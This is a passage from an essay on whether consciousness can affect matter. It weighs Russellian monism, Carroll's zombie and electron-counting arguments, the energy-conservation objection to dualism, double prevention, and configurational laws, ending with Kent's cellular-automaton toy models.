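Russellian monism avoids the conclusion that experience has no effects. Goff's *A Post-Galilean Paradigm* traces the idea to work in the 1920s by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington. Physics describes a particle's mass as its tendency to resist acceleration, and its charge as what determines how it affects and responds to electromagnetic fields. These descriptions of behaviour leave open what the particle is like in itself, apart from its effects on other things.

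Russellian monists say that experience comes from this inner nature. Some of them are panpsychists, who think it consists of very simple experiences and so consciousness exists throughout nature. Others think it consists of unknown "protophenomenal" properties, which are not experiences but make up experience when combined in the right way.

In *Putting Consciousness First*, the panpsychist philosopher Philip Goff compares doing physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. He writes that "the entire story of physics is the story of what consciousness does". On his view, charge is a form of consciousness, and physicists have been studying its effects without realising it.

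A monist can therefore agree that thirst moves an arm, which an epiphenomenalist must deny. Whether the monist also accepts completeness depends on the meaning of "physical". If the word covers whatever physicists' terms refer to, completeness is true and thirst is physical. If it means "fundamentally non-mental", as Montero proposes, panpsychism makes completeness false, because the basic causes of every movement are mental. Even then, every equation in the Core Theory could be exactly right. Carroll's evidence supports those equations, which panpsychists accept.

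Chalmers considers the combination problem easily the most serious problem for monists. A person has a unified field of experience, but a brain contains some 10²⁷ particles. If each particle had its own speck of experience, Chalmers says, one might expect "a disunified, jagged collection of phenomenal spikes". Scientists understand how particles make up a cell, but nobody knows how small experiences could make up a large one.

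Some monists try to avoid it by saying that experience is the inner nature of whole brain states, not of particles. Chalmers thinks this fails. If the laws governing particles already fix everything that happens, an inner nature found only in the whole brain has no effect on what happens, and the view becomes epiphenomenalism. If those laws leave some events unfixed and the inner nature of the whole brain helps determine them, the view becomes a form of interactionism.

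Russellian monism need not involve strong emergence. If someone who knew the inner nature of every particle, and how the particles were arranged, could work out what coffee tastes like, then human experience would be weakly emergent. Nobody could still derive it from physics alone, because physics doesn't describe those inner natures. But if the particles' experiences combined only because of some further basic law, human experience would be strongly emergent.

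### Why tighter limits on forces do not help

Experiments on forces compare observed motions with those a theory predicts. Physicalism, epiphenomenalism and Russellian monism all predict the same motions, so the results don't change the relative odds of these views. Even a fifth-force experiment a million times more sensitive than today's would not favour physicalism over epiphenomenalism. Failing to find new forces does count against interactionism, but that makes all three of the other views more likely.

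Roelofs (2021) defends panpsychism in *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?* and accepts this conclusion. Panpsychism and materialism (another name for physicalism) agree about everything that scientists can observe together. Critics sometimes object that this makes panpsychism untestable, but Roelofs replies that it makes materialism equally untestable.

Roelofs allows one exception, arguing that panpsychism predicts that I will be conscious, whereas physicalism gives me no reason to expect it. Each scientist can check this prediction only in their own case, and has already done so before studying any science. Physicalists dispute that their view fails to predict consciousness. Even if it does fail, the case against physicalism depends entirely on a private observation, which Carroll argues is worthless as evidence.

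### Carroll's zombie arguments

Carroll calls a view "passive mentalism" if it holds that mental features of the world do not affect how matter behaves. Such views allow for philosophical zombies, creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. A zombie would cry at funerals, laugh with puppies and sincerely insist that it is conscious.

Philosophers usually use zombies to argue against physicalism. Carroll shows that one can construct an argument of the same form in the other direction:

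| Argument against physicalism | Carroll's reversed argument |
|---|---|
| We can conceive of zombies. | We can conceive of consciousness as purely physical. |
| What we can conceive of is possible. | What we can conceive of is possible. |
| If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical. | If purely physical consciousness is possible, zombies are not. |
| So consciousness is not physical. | So zombies are impossible. |

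The two arguments cancel out, and Carroll doubts that either will persuade anyone on the other side. He has a better argument about what people say. Carroll (2021), in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, imagines two worlds that behave identically down to the last electron. P-world is purely physical, while Ψ-world is based on consciousness. (Carroll credits earlier versions of the argument to several philosophers, including Katalin Balog and Keith Frankish.)

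When someone in Ψ-world says, "I have conscious experiences," the Core Theory explains the movement of their lips and tongue through the particles and forces in their body. Someone in P-world says the same words for the same physical reasons. Carroll concludes that the words have no connection with whether the speaker has non-physical experiences. Since people adopt non-physical theories because introspection seems to reveal such experiences, he thinks the theories undermine their own support.

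Carroll's argument about speech is sound against epiphenomenalism. If experiences have no physical effects, they have never caused anyone to mention them, and a zombie Chalmers would have written all of Chalmers's papers. But Carroll also needs to show that people can know about their experiences only through such effects.

### How people know their own experience

Chalmers replies that evidence justifies beliefs, not utterances. A person and their zombie twin make the same sounds but have different beliefs, because experience is part of the person's belief.

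Chalmers (2003) develops this idea in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*. Suppose a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room finally sees a tomato. She attends to the new colour and thinks, "So this is what it is like." On Chalmers's account, the experienced quality is itself part of her belief, so the experience need not causally affect the belief. If the quality changed, the content of her thought would change with it, so a thought of this kind cannot be false. Her zombie twin could not have the same thought, because it has no such quality.

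Few beliefs are this secure. "I am in pain" applies a concept the speaker already had, and Chalmers accepts that such beliefs can be wrong. Someone who expects a burn may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. People can also be wrong about whether a belief is of the secure kind. *Chalmers on the Justification of Phenomenal Judgments* (2001) disputes Chalmers's earlier claim that direct acquaintance with our experiences makes our judgments about them certain. But he needs only some justification, not certainty, to answer Carroll.

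The reply shows that an epiphenomenalist can consistently claim to know about experience, but it does much less to persuade anyone else. Chalmers concedes that an outside observer may have no more reason to think that he is conscious than that his zombie twin is. His readers therefore cannot treat his papers as testimony, only as a prompt to examine their own experience. A physicalist can examine their own experience and agree that it is part of their belief about it, while holding that both are states of the brain. The epiphenomenalist also still has to explain the lucky coincidence that what people say about their experiences is so often right.

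### Happy and sad electrons

Panpsychists sometimes describe consciousness as a basic property of particles, like electric charge. Carroll tests the comparison by supposing that each electron can be either happy or sad, whatever its physical state. Physicists can easily check this, because quantum field theory requires them to count every state a particle can be in. An electron has two spin states, and so does its antiparticle, the positron. If each could also be happy or sad, it would have four states.

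Experiments could detect the extra states even if the electron's mood exerted no force. Each distinct kind of electron-positron pair that a collision can create adds to the total rate of pair production. If happy pairs and sad pairs were equally likely, collisions would produce pairs twice as often as the Core Theory predicts. Physicists have used this kind of counting to confirm that quarks come in three varieties, called colours, since collisions create quark pairs about three times as often as they would if there were only one colour.

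Hydrogen provides a more precise check. One gap between its energy levels is roughly 1,058 megahertz, and quantum fluctuations involving electrons and positrons change it by about 27 megahertz. If there were twice as many kinds of electron, that change would double, and physicists have measured the gap to about a hundredth of a megahertz.

Even ordinary chemistry would be different if electrons came in happy and sad versions. No two electrons in an atom can be in exactly the same state, so the lowest energy level holds two, one for each spin. If each spin came in a happy and a sad version, that level would hold four. Lithium is a reactive metal because its third electron sits in a higher level, but that electron would then settle into the lowest level with the other two.

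Carroll concludes that either all electrons have the same mental state, or mental states are unlike any physical property and somehow don't add to the number of states an electron can have. A panpsychist could instead tie mood to a physical state, so that electrons with one spin are happy and those with the other are sad, which adds no new states. But Carroll argues that if the physical state fixes the mental state, and the mental state leads to behaviour, one can predict the same behaviour from the physical state alone.

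Goff replies that charge is itself the experience, so there is no middle step in which charge causes an experience that then pushes the electron. On his view, physicists call the experience "charge" because of what it does, and the electron has no additional states. Carroll also objects that an electron's charge never changes, whereas conscious states do. Goff sees nothing incoherent in a very simple mind whose experience never changes, and says that human experience changes because processes in the brain do.

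Goff's reply succeeds against the counting argument, because that argument rules out a mental state added to the known properties, not a mental nature that those properties already have. But the reply makes the combination problem harder. If every electron has the same charge and therefore the same corresponding experience, panpsychists must explain how very few basic qualities produce both the taste of coffee and the pain of toothache, depending only on how particles are arranged.

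### Does the hardware get any credit?

Carroll and Goff continued the argument in a November 2021 debate on a podcast that Goff hosts with Frankish. Goff compared consciousness to the hardware that runs a computer program. Carroll replied afterwards with the example of two identical coffee cups, one on a wooden table and one on an iron table. The iron table holds up its cup, but the fact that it is iron does not explain why the cup stays up, since wood works equally well. Likewise, if the same program can run on different hardware, the nature of the hardware makes no difference to the result. Carroll concluded that consciousness does not explain human behaviour.

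Goff replied in *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021) that a program's ability to run on other machines does not mean that the machine running it does nothing. He thinks that if consciousness underlies behaviour as a laptop's hardware underlies its word processor, then consciousness has as large a causal role as anyone could reasonably want.

Goff and Carroll are answering different questions. A photograph of a mountain exists because of the mountain, even if a forger could have made an identical picture on a computer. Goff is right that consciousness could similarly produce behaviour, even if the same behaviour could occur without it. But someone who had only the photograph could not tell whether the mountain was real, and Carroll is right that people's reports of experience, taken alone, cannot show whether the world's inner nature is conscious. A panpsychist who wants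 evidence must still rely on direct knowledge of experience, as an epiphenomenalist does.

The 2021 exchange, later published as the book *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, was a set of essays in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* about Goff's book *Galileo's Error*. Goff recounts that three contributors, Marina Cortês, Lee Smolin and Clelia Verde, shared Carroll's worry that consciousness would not matter if it had no part in the laws of motion, but responded by proposing new physics in which it has a part. The physicist Carlo Rovelli instead questioned whether consciousness poses a special problem at all, because what people can conceive of depends on their concepts, which change. Goff answered that we know with more certainty that we have experiences than we know any scientific fact.

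In the same replies, Goff defends a second kind of panpsychism, which adds new causal powers of the kind that O'Connor and Wong attribute to whole brains. Goff denies that this modifies the Core Theory, which would still correctly describe the powers that particles have by themselves. Even if he is right about that, completeness would be false, because physical laws about particles would not fix the chances of what happens in the brain. Experiments could therefore count against this kind of panpsychism, though not against the other.

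Goff once rejected such powers because, like Papineau, he thought scientists would probably have found them by now. Conversations with neuroscientists changed his mind. He now thinks researchers know too little about how cells carry out the brain's larger functions to say whether such powers exist, and notes that one pixel of a typical brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons. Carroll's demand for an exact theory applies to these powers too, and he wants that theory to explain what happens to the conservation of energy.

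## Does the conservation of energy keep minds from moving matter?

Many philosophers think the conservation of energy already rules out interactionism, without Carroll's field theory or any experiments on brains. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that dualism apparently violates this principle, and that the conflict "is widely regarded as the inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism". His argument runs roughly as follows:

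1. A non-physical mind has no mass or energy.
2. To move the body, it must change the path of something in the brain.
3. Any change of path is an acceleration, which takes energy.
4. So a mind that moved the body would create energy.
5. Nothing creates or destroys energy, so no such mind moves the body.

Leibniz had used a similar argument against Descartes.

Step 3 is not quite right. The Earth's gravity bends the path of a satellite in a circular orbit without changing the satellite's speed or energy. But bending a path changes momentum, which physicists also take to be conserved, so Dennett could repair the step by adding momentum to it. Step 5 is harder to defend, because it applies a law to brains, and physicists have tested that law mostly on other things.

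### Why energy stays constant

Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, calls the argument from energy conservation "brain-free" because it requires no study of the brain. He points out that physicists derive the conservation of energy from the assumption that the laws governing a system do not change with time, rather than holding that energy is conserved unconditionally.

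The derivation uses a function called the Lagrangian, L, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy. For a particle of mass *m* at position *x*, moving with velocity *v*:

L = ½mv² − V(x, t)

The potential energy V depends directly on the time *t* only if the forces themselves change with time. Newton's second law, that force equals the rate of change of momentum, becomes:

∂L/∂x = d/dt (∂L/∂v)

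The left side is the force, and ∂L/∂v is the momentum, *mv*. The particle's energy is:

E = v(∂L/∂v) − L = ½mv² + V

To find how the energy changes, we differentiate it, writing *a* for acceleration:

dE/dt = a(∂L/∂v) + v d/dt(∂L/∂v) − v(∂L/∂x) − a(∂L/∂v) − ∂L/∂t

The two terms containing *a* cancel, and Newton's law makes the two terms containing *v* cancel as well. This leaves:

dE/dt = −∂L/∂t

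Here ∂L/∂t is the rate at which L changes with time when the particle's position and velocity are held fixed. If the laws are the same at all times, this rate is zero and energy is conserved.

Pitts illustrates the opposite case by supposing that gravity is weaker on Tuesdays. Lifting a one-kilogram weight by 10 metres on Tuesday would take 90 joules, but lowering it on Wednesday would give back 100. Repeating this every week would yield a gain of 10 joules each time.

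A mind that pushes only when it decides to would have the same effect. Suppose a mind pushes a two-kilogram ball, initially at rest on a frictionless track, with a force of 4 newtons for one second. The Lagrangian is ½mv² + F(t)x, where F is 4 during that second and zero at all other times. The ball accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, so by the end of the second it has travelled one metre and is moving at 2 metres per second, with a kinetic energy of 4 joules. During the push, the potential energy −Fx falls from zero to −4 joules, so the total remains zero. When the mind stops pushing, the potential energy returns to zero but the ball keeps its 4 joules, so the universe has 4 joules more than before the push.

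In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a general version of this result and its converse. Energy is conserved if and only if the laws do not change with time, and momentum is conserved if and only if they do not change from place to place. A mind that acts on one body on Earth now, but did not act on Mars a hundred years ago, therefore violates both conservation laws.

### The circle in the argument

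Pitts therefore accepts step 4 but thinks step 5 begs the question. Saying that energy is conserved in brains is nearly the same as saying that no outside influence acts there, which is what an interactionist denies. An interactionist who knows the physics can agree that minds violate conservation and ask, in Pitts's words, "Have you looked at the brain closely enough?"

The philosopher Mario Bunge feared that if minds violated conservation, then physics, chemistry, biology and even economics would collapse. This would not follow, because modern physicists state the law separately for every place. The energy in a small region can change only by flowing across the region's boundary. If ρ is the energy per unit of volume and J is its flow, then:

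∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0

The term ∇·J measures how fast energy flows out of a point. Suppose that in one second 100 units of energy enter a speck of brain tissue and 90 leave. The energy stored there should rise by 10. If it rises by 11, the right side of the equation is 1 instead of zero in that speck, but it can still be zero everywhere else. Pitts calls this "gentle failure".

Evidence from refrigerators is therefore of little relevance here. Pitts (2020) remarks in *Conservation of Energy* that it would be highly relevant to someone who believed that souls act on refrigerators, but that nobody has ever believed this. Atwater did measure men with working brains in his chamber, but his measurements could have missed thousands of joules a day.

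A defender of step 5 could reply that we do not usually demand a separate test for every kind of object, such as a check that toothbrushes conserve energy. Pitts answers that there are serious arguments for dualism but none for treating toothbrushes as an exception. But the best-known arguments for dualism, about zombies and the colour-blind scientist, do not show that experience moves anything, so they give no reason to expect that brains fail to conserve energy.

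The history of physics also gives some support to step 5. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield, whom Pitts quotes, notes that physicists have seriously questioned energy conservation several times but nobody has established a violation. Bohr, for example, wrongly doubted that energy is conserved when neutrons decay. This record is a reason to expect conservation in a new setting, though a much weaker one than a measurement in that setting.

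In *Conservation of Energy Is Relevant to Physicalism*, Koksvik answers Montero's claim that the law is irrelevant and tries to make the argument work without begging the question. Montero argues that a valid version would also have to assume that causes transfer energy and that anything with energy is physical. She thinks these two premises would make the law unnecessary. Koksvik avoids both premises by imagining an omnipotent being that moves one particle in a brain by magic. However the being did this, the brain's energy would very probably change. He then argues that energy is conserved in any system that no energy enters or leaves, that the physical world is such a system, and that a non-physical mind could not change it without changing its energy.

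The first of these claims is the weak one. In the example of the ball, no energy flowed in from the mind, yet the ball's energy rose because the force on it changed with time. Pitts's version of the law allows for this, since it applies only when the governing laws stay the same, but Koksvik's version rules it out from the start. Koksvik admits that the argument is not conclusive and that the law "has not been tested in the full range of circumstances".

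### Attempts to balance the books

Many interactionists have tried to show that minds can act on matter without violating conservation. Some suggest that physical energy turns into mental energy and back again. Pitts replies that energy is a mathematical quantity, so defenders of mental energy must supply a formula for how much of it there is at each place and how it flows. Without such a formula, "mental energy" shares only its name with energy in physics.

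Others suggest that when a mind adds energy to the brain, an equal amount disappears somewhere else. The universe's total energy would then stay the same, but local conservation would be violated in both places, because the energy would not have crossed the space between them. It is also hard to see what would remove the energy from the other place, unless a second soul were always there to do it.

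Lowe proposed that a mind might slightly alter the constants of physics inside the brain. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, argue that this would not conserve energy either. For example, if a mind briefly weakened the repulsion between two electrons, they could come together using less energy than they would gain in flying apart once the repulsion returned to normal.

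Pitts thinks the successful reply is that conservation holds only when there are no outside influences. Martin Knutzen and Christian August Crusius gave this answer to Leibniz's followers in eighteenth-century Germany. Pitts considers Averill and Keating's 1981 paper *Does Interactionism Violate a Law of Classical Physics?* the best modern version before his own. They relied on a standard graduate mechanics textbook, which says that momentum and energy are conserved only if no external force acts. They also saw that a mind could exert a force without having energy of its own, as the mind pushing the ball does. Mohrhoff's *Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws* (1997) accepts that interactionism implies departures from the laws of physics, and suggests that the conscious self modifies the electromagnetic interactions between particles.

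Pitts's argument assumes that the mind acts from outside, with forces that come and go without following a fixed physical law. A configurational law could instead describe a force that conserves energy, like the mental force that many nineteenth-century scientists accepted. Suppose the force's potential energy, M, depends only on the distances between particles and is zero unless they form a living brain. The formula for M doesn't change over time, so ∂L/∂t is zero and energy is conserved.

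Pitts objects to such proposals, arguing that an influence compatible with conservation would have to be the same everywhere and always. But here the law is the same everywhere and only its effects differ, just as gravity follows one law but pulls more strongly near a star than far away. Energy conservation is therefore a weaker objection to strong emergence than to a soul that intervenes from outside.

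Local conservation does create a difficulty for M. If M connected distant particles directly, energy could disappear from one nerve cell and appear in another without passing between them. An emergentist could avoid this by adding a field that carries the energy across, but Carroll's arguments against unknown fields would then apply.

### General relativity

Conservation is less straightforward in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Gravity can add energy to matter or remove it, but the amount of gravitational energy at a place depends on the coordinates a physicist chooses. Most experts conclude that gravitational energy has no definite location, so no exact local conservation law covers gravity and matter together. Collins argues in *Modern Physics and the Energy Conservation Objection to Mind-Body Dualism* that the objection to dualism fails because of how current physics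 treats conservation. If gravity already prevents exact conservation, a mind that moved matter would not violate an exact law. Mohrhoff uses the same defence.

Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, argues that general relativity makes it harder for minds to influence matter. Einstein's equations relate the curvature of spacetime to the energy and momentum of matter. Mathematical rules called the Bianchi identities guarantee that the curvature side balances at every point, so the matter side must balance too. Similarly, the equations of electromagnetism have no solution in which electric charge appears from nowhere. If a mind simply added energy to an ion, Einstein's equations would have no solution either.

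In Pitts's simplest case, the mind's influence is a single number at each point in space and time. The identities then require this number to be the same everywhere and at all times. A decision to raise an arm doesn't act equally on the whole universe throughout its history, so the number must be zero, meaning the mind has no influence.

This objection assumes that Einstein's equations hold exactly in brains, whereas the older one starts by assuming that energy is conserved there. An interactionist who expects ions to disobey the usual equations might also expect a tiny exception to Einstein's. Pitts says that the difficulty may diminish in more complicated models. One could, for instance, give the mental influence its own energy and equation of motion, so that it loses whatever the ion gains. The equations would then balance, but the mind would act through an additional field that physicists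 could look for.

### Acting without pushing

All these arguments assume that something non-physical, such as a mind, can help determine a physical event only by changing or redistributing energy. Gibb rejects this assumption, which is one of two hidden premises she finds in the step from conservation to completeness. The other is that nothing can redistribute energy without supplying some. Broad rejected that premise, holding that minds prompt transfers of energy without contributing any.

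She gives the example of a barrier that protects a vase from a flying rock. Someone presses a button that blows up the barrier, and the rock breaks the vase. This person makes a difference to the vase without pushing it. Philosophers call this double prevention, because pressing the button prevents the barrier from preventing the breakage.

Gibb applies the idea to a woman called Kate, who wants to keep still but has a stronger desire to flick some hair from her eye. A nerve cell fires in a way that normally raises her arm. Her desire to keep still would stop the cell from having this effect, but the stronger desire blocks the weaker one, and her arm goes up. If both desires are non-physical, the stronger one has helped to determine a movement by acting only on another desire, without adding energy to the brain or moving any around.

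But if the stronger desire were missing, the weaker one would stop the nerve cell from moving the arm, and Gibb accepts that this would probably violate conservation. She replies that this never happens, because the brain event that makes the cell fire also produces the stronger desire. The two desires therefore cancel every time, and a physicist who knew about neither could predict Kate's movements correctly. Gibb says science would probably not detect such a role for the mind. The evidence would be the same if neither desire had any power over the brain.

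In *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen describes a similar case, a game of billiards that is physically identical to one in our world. A non-physical substance, ectoplasm, is about to stop a ball on its way to a pocket, but a second substance, "prevectoplasm", stops the ectoplasm first. The ball rolls in exactly as physics predicts. It would have stopped without the prevectoplasm, so Tiehen counts the prevectoplasm as one of the causes. He concludes that completeness could be false even if every physical truth about our world held.

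One objection is that absences are not causes. The prevectoplasm affects the ball only by preventing interference, and an interference that never happens cannot push anything. The philosopher Phil Dowe denies that double prevention is real causation; he explains causation through the exchange of quantities such as energy. Gibb agrees with the denial, because on her theory causes work through their powers, and an absence has none. She calls Kate's stronger desire an "enabling" event instead of a cause, though she thinks enabling events matter just as much.

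Tiehen holds that a cause is whatever makes a difference, and he notes that denying this creates a problem for ordinary movement. Movement seems to depend on double prevention, in which one event removes something that was preventing another. In a resting muscle, a protein covers the sites where the filaments would grip each other, and the muscle contracts when calcium moves the protein aside. If double prevention is not causation, then even a purely physical decision may not cause an arm to rise.

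However this dispute turns out, Tiehen's case threatens completeness only if completeness is a claim about causes. The laws of physics and the earlier collision still fix the path of his ball, so completeness stated in terms of laws and chances is also true in his imagined world. Double prevention may allow a non-physical mind to be one of the causes of a movement, but it does not allow the mind to produce a movement that physics would not predict.

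### Physics without causes

Talk of causes also creates a problem for physicalists, because many philosophers think fundamental physics contains no causes. Causes normally come before their effects, but the basic equations of motion work equally well in both directions of time. We also pick out one event as the cause of another, whereas the equations relate an event to everything in a vast region of its past. In Tiehen's example, nothing in fundamental physics makes Lee Harvey Oswald's rifle shot more of a cause of President Kennedy's death than the publication of a philosophy paper in 1951.

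Ney (2016), in *Microphysical Causation and the Case for Physicalism*, sees a tension between this view and Papineau's historical argument, which relies on causal explanations at the smallest scale. Papineau now accepts that there are no causes at that scale. According to Tiehen, Ney responds by suggesting keeping causation in fundamental physics. Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, defends the causal argument against Tiehen's earlier charge that it is circular at best.

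Tiehen would rather argue for physicalism from simplicity than from causation. He says a causal argument cannot show that causation itself is physical, because causal relations, unlike a non-physical mind, are not in danger of lacking effects. Physicalists need another argument to show this, and the obvious one is that a purely physical world is simpler than a physical world with something added. But if this argument works for causation, it should work for consciousness too, making the causal argument unnecessary. Many dualists will not find the simplicity argument persuasive, because a simpler theory is better only if it leaves nothing out, and they think physicalism leaves out experience.

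Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, defend mental causation on the ground that physics contains no causes. The equation *f* = *ma* does not mark either side as the cause. Someone who wants to move an object treats the force as the cause, because one normally changes an acceleration by changing the force, not the reverse. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi write this as *a* := *f*/*m*. Similarly, warming a room raises the reading on a thermometer, but tampering with the reading does not warm the room. Since the equations of physics do not distinguish cause from effect, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that causal closure has no definition in physics.

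They describe a system with two levels, in which changes at the higher, mental level alter the lower level through feedback, so the lower level is not causally closed. But replacing every := with an ordinary equals sign gives a deterministic physical system with no extra force or energy. The model may give psychologists a useful way to talk about decisions, but it does not support interactionists who think minds deflect ions, because earlier physical states still determine every later one.

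Physicalists can avoid the problem the way they avoid Tiehen's billiard game, by defining completeness without mentioning causes. They then need evidence that the known laws hold inside brains, but not a theory of causation.

### What conservation adds

Conservation cannot provide that evidence by itself, and Pitts doubts that anyone could easily test it directly in a brain. The formula for the energy at a point comes from a physical theory, and no instrument measures that energy the way a thermometer measures temperature. He recommends testing whether the theory's equations of motion hold and checking mathematically that they do not change with time. If the particles in a brain obey those equations, conservation follows and adds no further evidence against interactionism.

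Conservation would be more useful if the particles did not obey the equations, because the missing or surplus energy would indicate the size of the unknown influence. That energy might be very small. As Pitts recounts, James Clerk Maxwell and other nineteenth-century scientists compared the mind to someone firing a gun, who supplies only the slight effort on the trigger while the powder supplies the rest. Butterfield grants that energy gains in brains might be too small to notice, but says interactionists must show that this is likely. To do so, they would have to say which part of a nerve cell serves as the trigger and how much energy a mind must supply to set it off.

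## Do laws tested on a few particles hold inside a brain?

A mind could trigger a nerve cell only if the ordinary laws failed somewhere inside the cell. Carroll doubts that they do. But collider experiments usually examine a few particles at a time, so he concedes that laws which take effect only in complex collections of particles are "not necessarily ruled out by data we currently have". O'Connor, Wilson and Gillett describe laws of roughly this kind.

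The Core Theory might stop working above a certain number of particles or degree of complexity, even at low energies, so comparing energies does not settle the matter. Carroll gives the example of a force that particles would produce when they form a human brain but not when they form a cantaloupe. He knows of no careful investigation of this possibility and sees little motivation for one.

### How an electron could depend on a whole brain

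Carroll's main reason for doubt is locality. Suppose an electron sits in the membrane of a nerve cell while someone tastes coffee. The pattern of brain activity that goes with the taste may extend over several centimetres. According to the Core Theory, that pattern can affect the electron only by changing the fields at the electron's position, and an electron in a rock with the same fields around it would behave the same way.

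Locality does allow a field's rates of change at a point to matter, including how fast the field changes, how fast that rate changes, and so on. These carry some information about the surroundings, and with enough of them one could work out the field's values nearby. An effective field theory has terms for these rates, but each further rate of change makes a term smaller by a factor of about 1/(*L*Λ), where *L* is the distance over which the field varies and Λ is the cutoff. With a cutoff of 10¹¹ eV, the factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a field that varies over the width of an atom and about 2 × 10⁻¹³ for one that varies over the width of a cell.

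Some parts of living things behave differently depending on the whole. Bacteria switch genes on or off according to how many other bacteria are nearby, which biologists call quorum sensing. Carroll accepts such cases because a bacterium has internal machinery that can measure its surroundings and keep a record of them. In the Core Theory, an electron has no internal parts that could keep such a record. Even the bacterium depends on a local process, since it detects its neighbours through molecules that reach its surface.

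An emergentist can fairly reply that physicists have tested locality on the same small systems as the other laws. But the emergentist's view then requires a larger change to physics than adding a force. A configurational law that depends on distant particles also gives up locality, a principle that determines which terms physicists may write in the equation.

Relativity is easier to accommodate. An influence that depended on the state of the whole brain at the same instant would conflict with it, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. But the influence could depend on the brain's state a nanosecond earlier without any noticeable delay, since light crosses a brain in about half a nanosecond and a nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond. Something would still have to carry the information across the brain, and if that were a quantum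 field, Carroll's limits on unknown fields would apply.

### A nearly empty brain

Carroll also argues that a brain is not an extreme environment. It contains about 10²⁷ particles in 1,260 cubic centimetres. To judge how densely packed they are, he uses the electron's Compton wavelength, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres. Confining an electron to a much smaller space than this takes enough energy to create new particles. About 10³² cubes of this width would fit inside a brain, more than 100,000 for every particle. The proton's Compton wavelength is some 1,800 times shorter, so roughly 10¹⁵ cubes of that width would fit for every particle. Carroll concludes that a brain is "practically empty space" by the standards of particle physics, and that there is no reason from physics to expect the Core Theory to fail there.

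The calculation is a good argument against a law that takes effect only when particles are packed closely enough. A lump of iron, which is almost eight times as dense as a brain, would meet that condition more easily than a brain would, and an atomic nucleus, where the protons and neutrons nearly touch, would meet it far more easily.

But density is the wrong measure if the new law depends on how particles are organised. A brain homogenised in a blender would contain the same particles at almost the same density, but it could no longer think. An emergentist expects the law to apply before the blending and not after, and the two states can't be distinguished by density.

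Density matters again if laws are local, because a local law about groups of particles can apply only where the members of a group meet at a point. If the brain's particles were scattered at random, the chance of finding two others in the same cube as a given electron would be less than one in ten billion, and a group of a thousand would in practice never gather. If the law is not local, the members can be in separate nerve cells, and the empty space between them makes no difference. The calculation therefore strengthens the case against configurational laws for someone who already accepts locality, but it gives no independent reason to accept locality.

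### Masses and charges that depend on the situation

Carroll shows how someone might write such a law down. He starts with the part of the Core Theory that describes electrons, nuclei and the electromagnetic field, and allows the mass *m* and charge *q* of each kind of particle to depend on the situation, S:

*m*ₙ → *m*ₙ(S),  *q*ₙ → *q*ₙ(S)

With these changes, and without the indices for direction, the equation becomes:

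amplitude = ∫ [DA] [Dψ] exp{ i ∫ d⁴x [ Σₙ ψ̄ₙ(iγ∂ + *q*ₙ(S)γA − *m*ₙ(S))ψₙ − ¼F² ] }

Here ψₙ is the field of the *n*th kind of charged particle, A describes the electromagnetic field, F gives its strength, and γ is a set of fixed numbers used to describe spin. In ordinary physics, *m* and *q* are constants, so an electron has the same mass in a rock as in a brain. In the modified equation, S might include a measure of consciousness. Carroll suggests one from integrated information theory, which scores a system by how much information the whole carries beyond that in its parts.

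Small changes in the constants could have large effects on a brain. The energies of chemical bonds are proportional to the electron's mass. Suppose molecules must collide with at least 0.5 eV of energy to react. If S raised the electron's mass by 1%, that threshold would rise by 0.005 eV, and the reaction would run about 17% more slowly at body temperature. Such a change could alter what a person says or does.

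Carroll does not claim that such a theory is impossible. He asks its author to meet the standards that physicists apply to any other new law, which means specifying:

- what S is, exactly enough for someone to calculate it from a full description of a brain or a cantaloupe;
- how S changes over time, including any separate laws for its mental part;
- how much each mass and charge changes for a given value of S;
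- whether energy and momentum are conserved, and if so, where they come from and go to;
- how the chances of all possible outcomes still add up to 100%;
- how the theory fits with locality, with the symmetries of the known laws, and with past experiments.

The demand about energy is hard to meet. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², an electron's mass is equivalent to 511,000 eV, so raising it by 1% takes about 5,100 eV, over a thousand times the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms. Doing this to every electron in a cell with a mass of a billionth of a gram would take about 0.27 joules, enough to warm the cell by tens of millions of degrees if released as heat.

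If the change could instead use no more than 0.03 eV per electron, about the energy of random heat motion, the mass could rise by only 6 parts in 100 million, and the reaction would slow by about one part in a million. Varying masses is therefore an inefficient way to affect what a brain does if energy is conserved. Variable charges would also require new equations for electromagnetism, since under the present ones charge cannot appear from nowhere. An emergentist would do better to propose a small extra force on ions that depends on how the surrounding particles are arranged.

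### A toy universe with a configurational law

Nobody has written a theory of the brain that meets Carroll's standards, but the physicist Adrian Kent has written exact configurational laws for a much simpler world. *Toy Models of Top Down Causation* (Kent 2019) starts from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and update together in steps. Under the rule he uses, rule 110, a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. It becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour was 1, unless all three cells were 1. Otherwise it becomes 0.

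This simple local rule produces a regular background pattern, which Kent calls the "ether". Certain disturbances, called gliders, move through the ether and keep their shape, rather like particles. When two gliders collide, they may produce new ones.

Kent then adds a small probability that a single cell in the row at time zero is flipped to the wrong value. A flip far from any glider usually causes ripples that die out, but a flip close to a glider can destroy it or turn it into something else. Kent tried flipping each of 21 neighbouring cells between two gliders that were about to interact. Six of the flips made no difference to the gliders that eventually emerged, and three others all led to the same new result, a single glider.

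So far everything in this world is weakly emergent, since the rule for cells and the chances of flips determine what gliders do. Kent makes it strongly emergent by adding a law about the gliders themselves. The law gives each final outcome a weight, *w*, and changes its probability:

modified probability = *C* × *w* × ordinary probability

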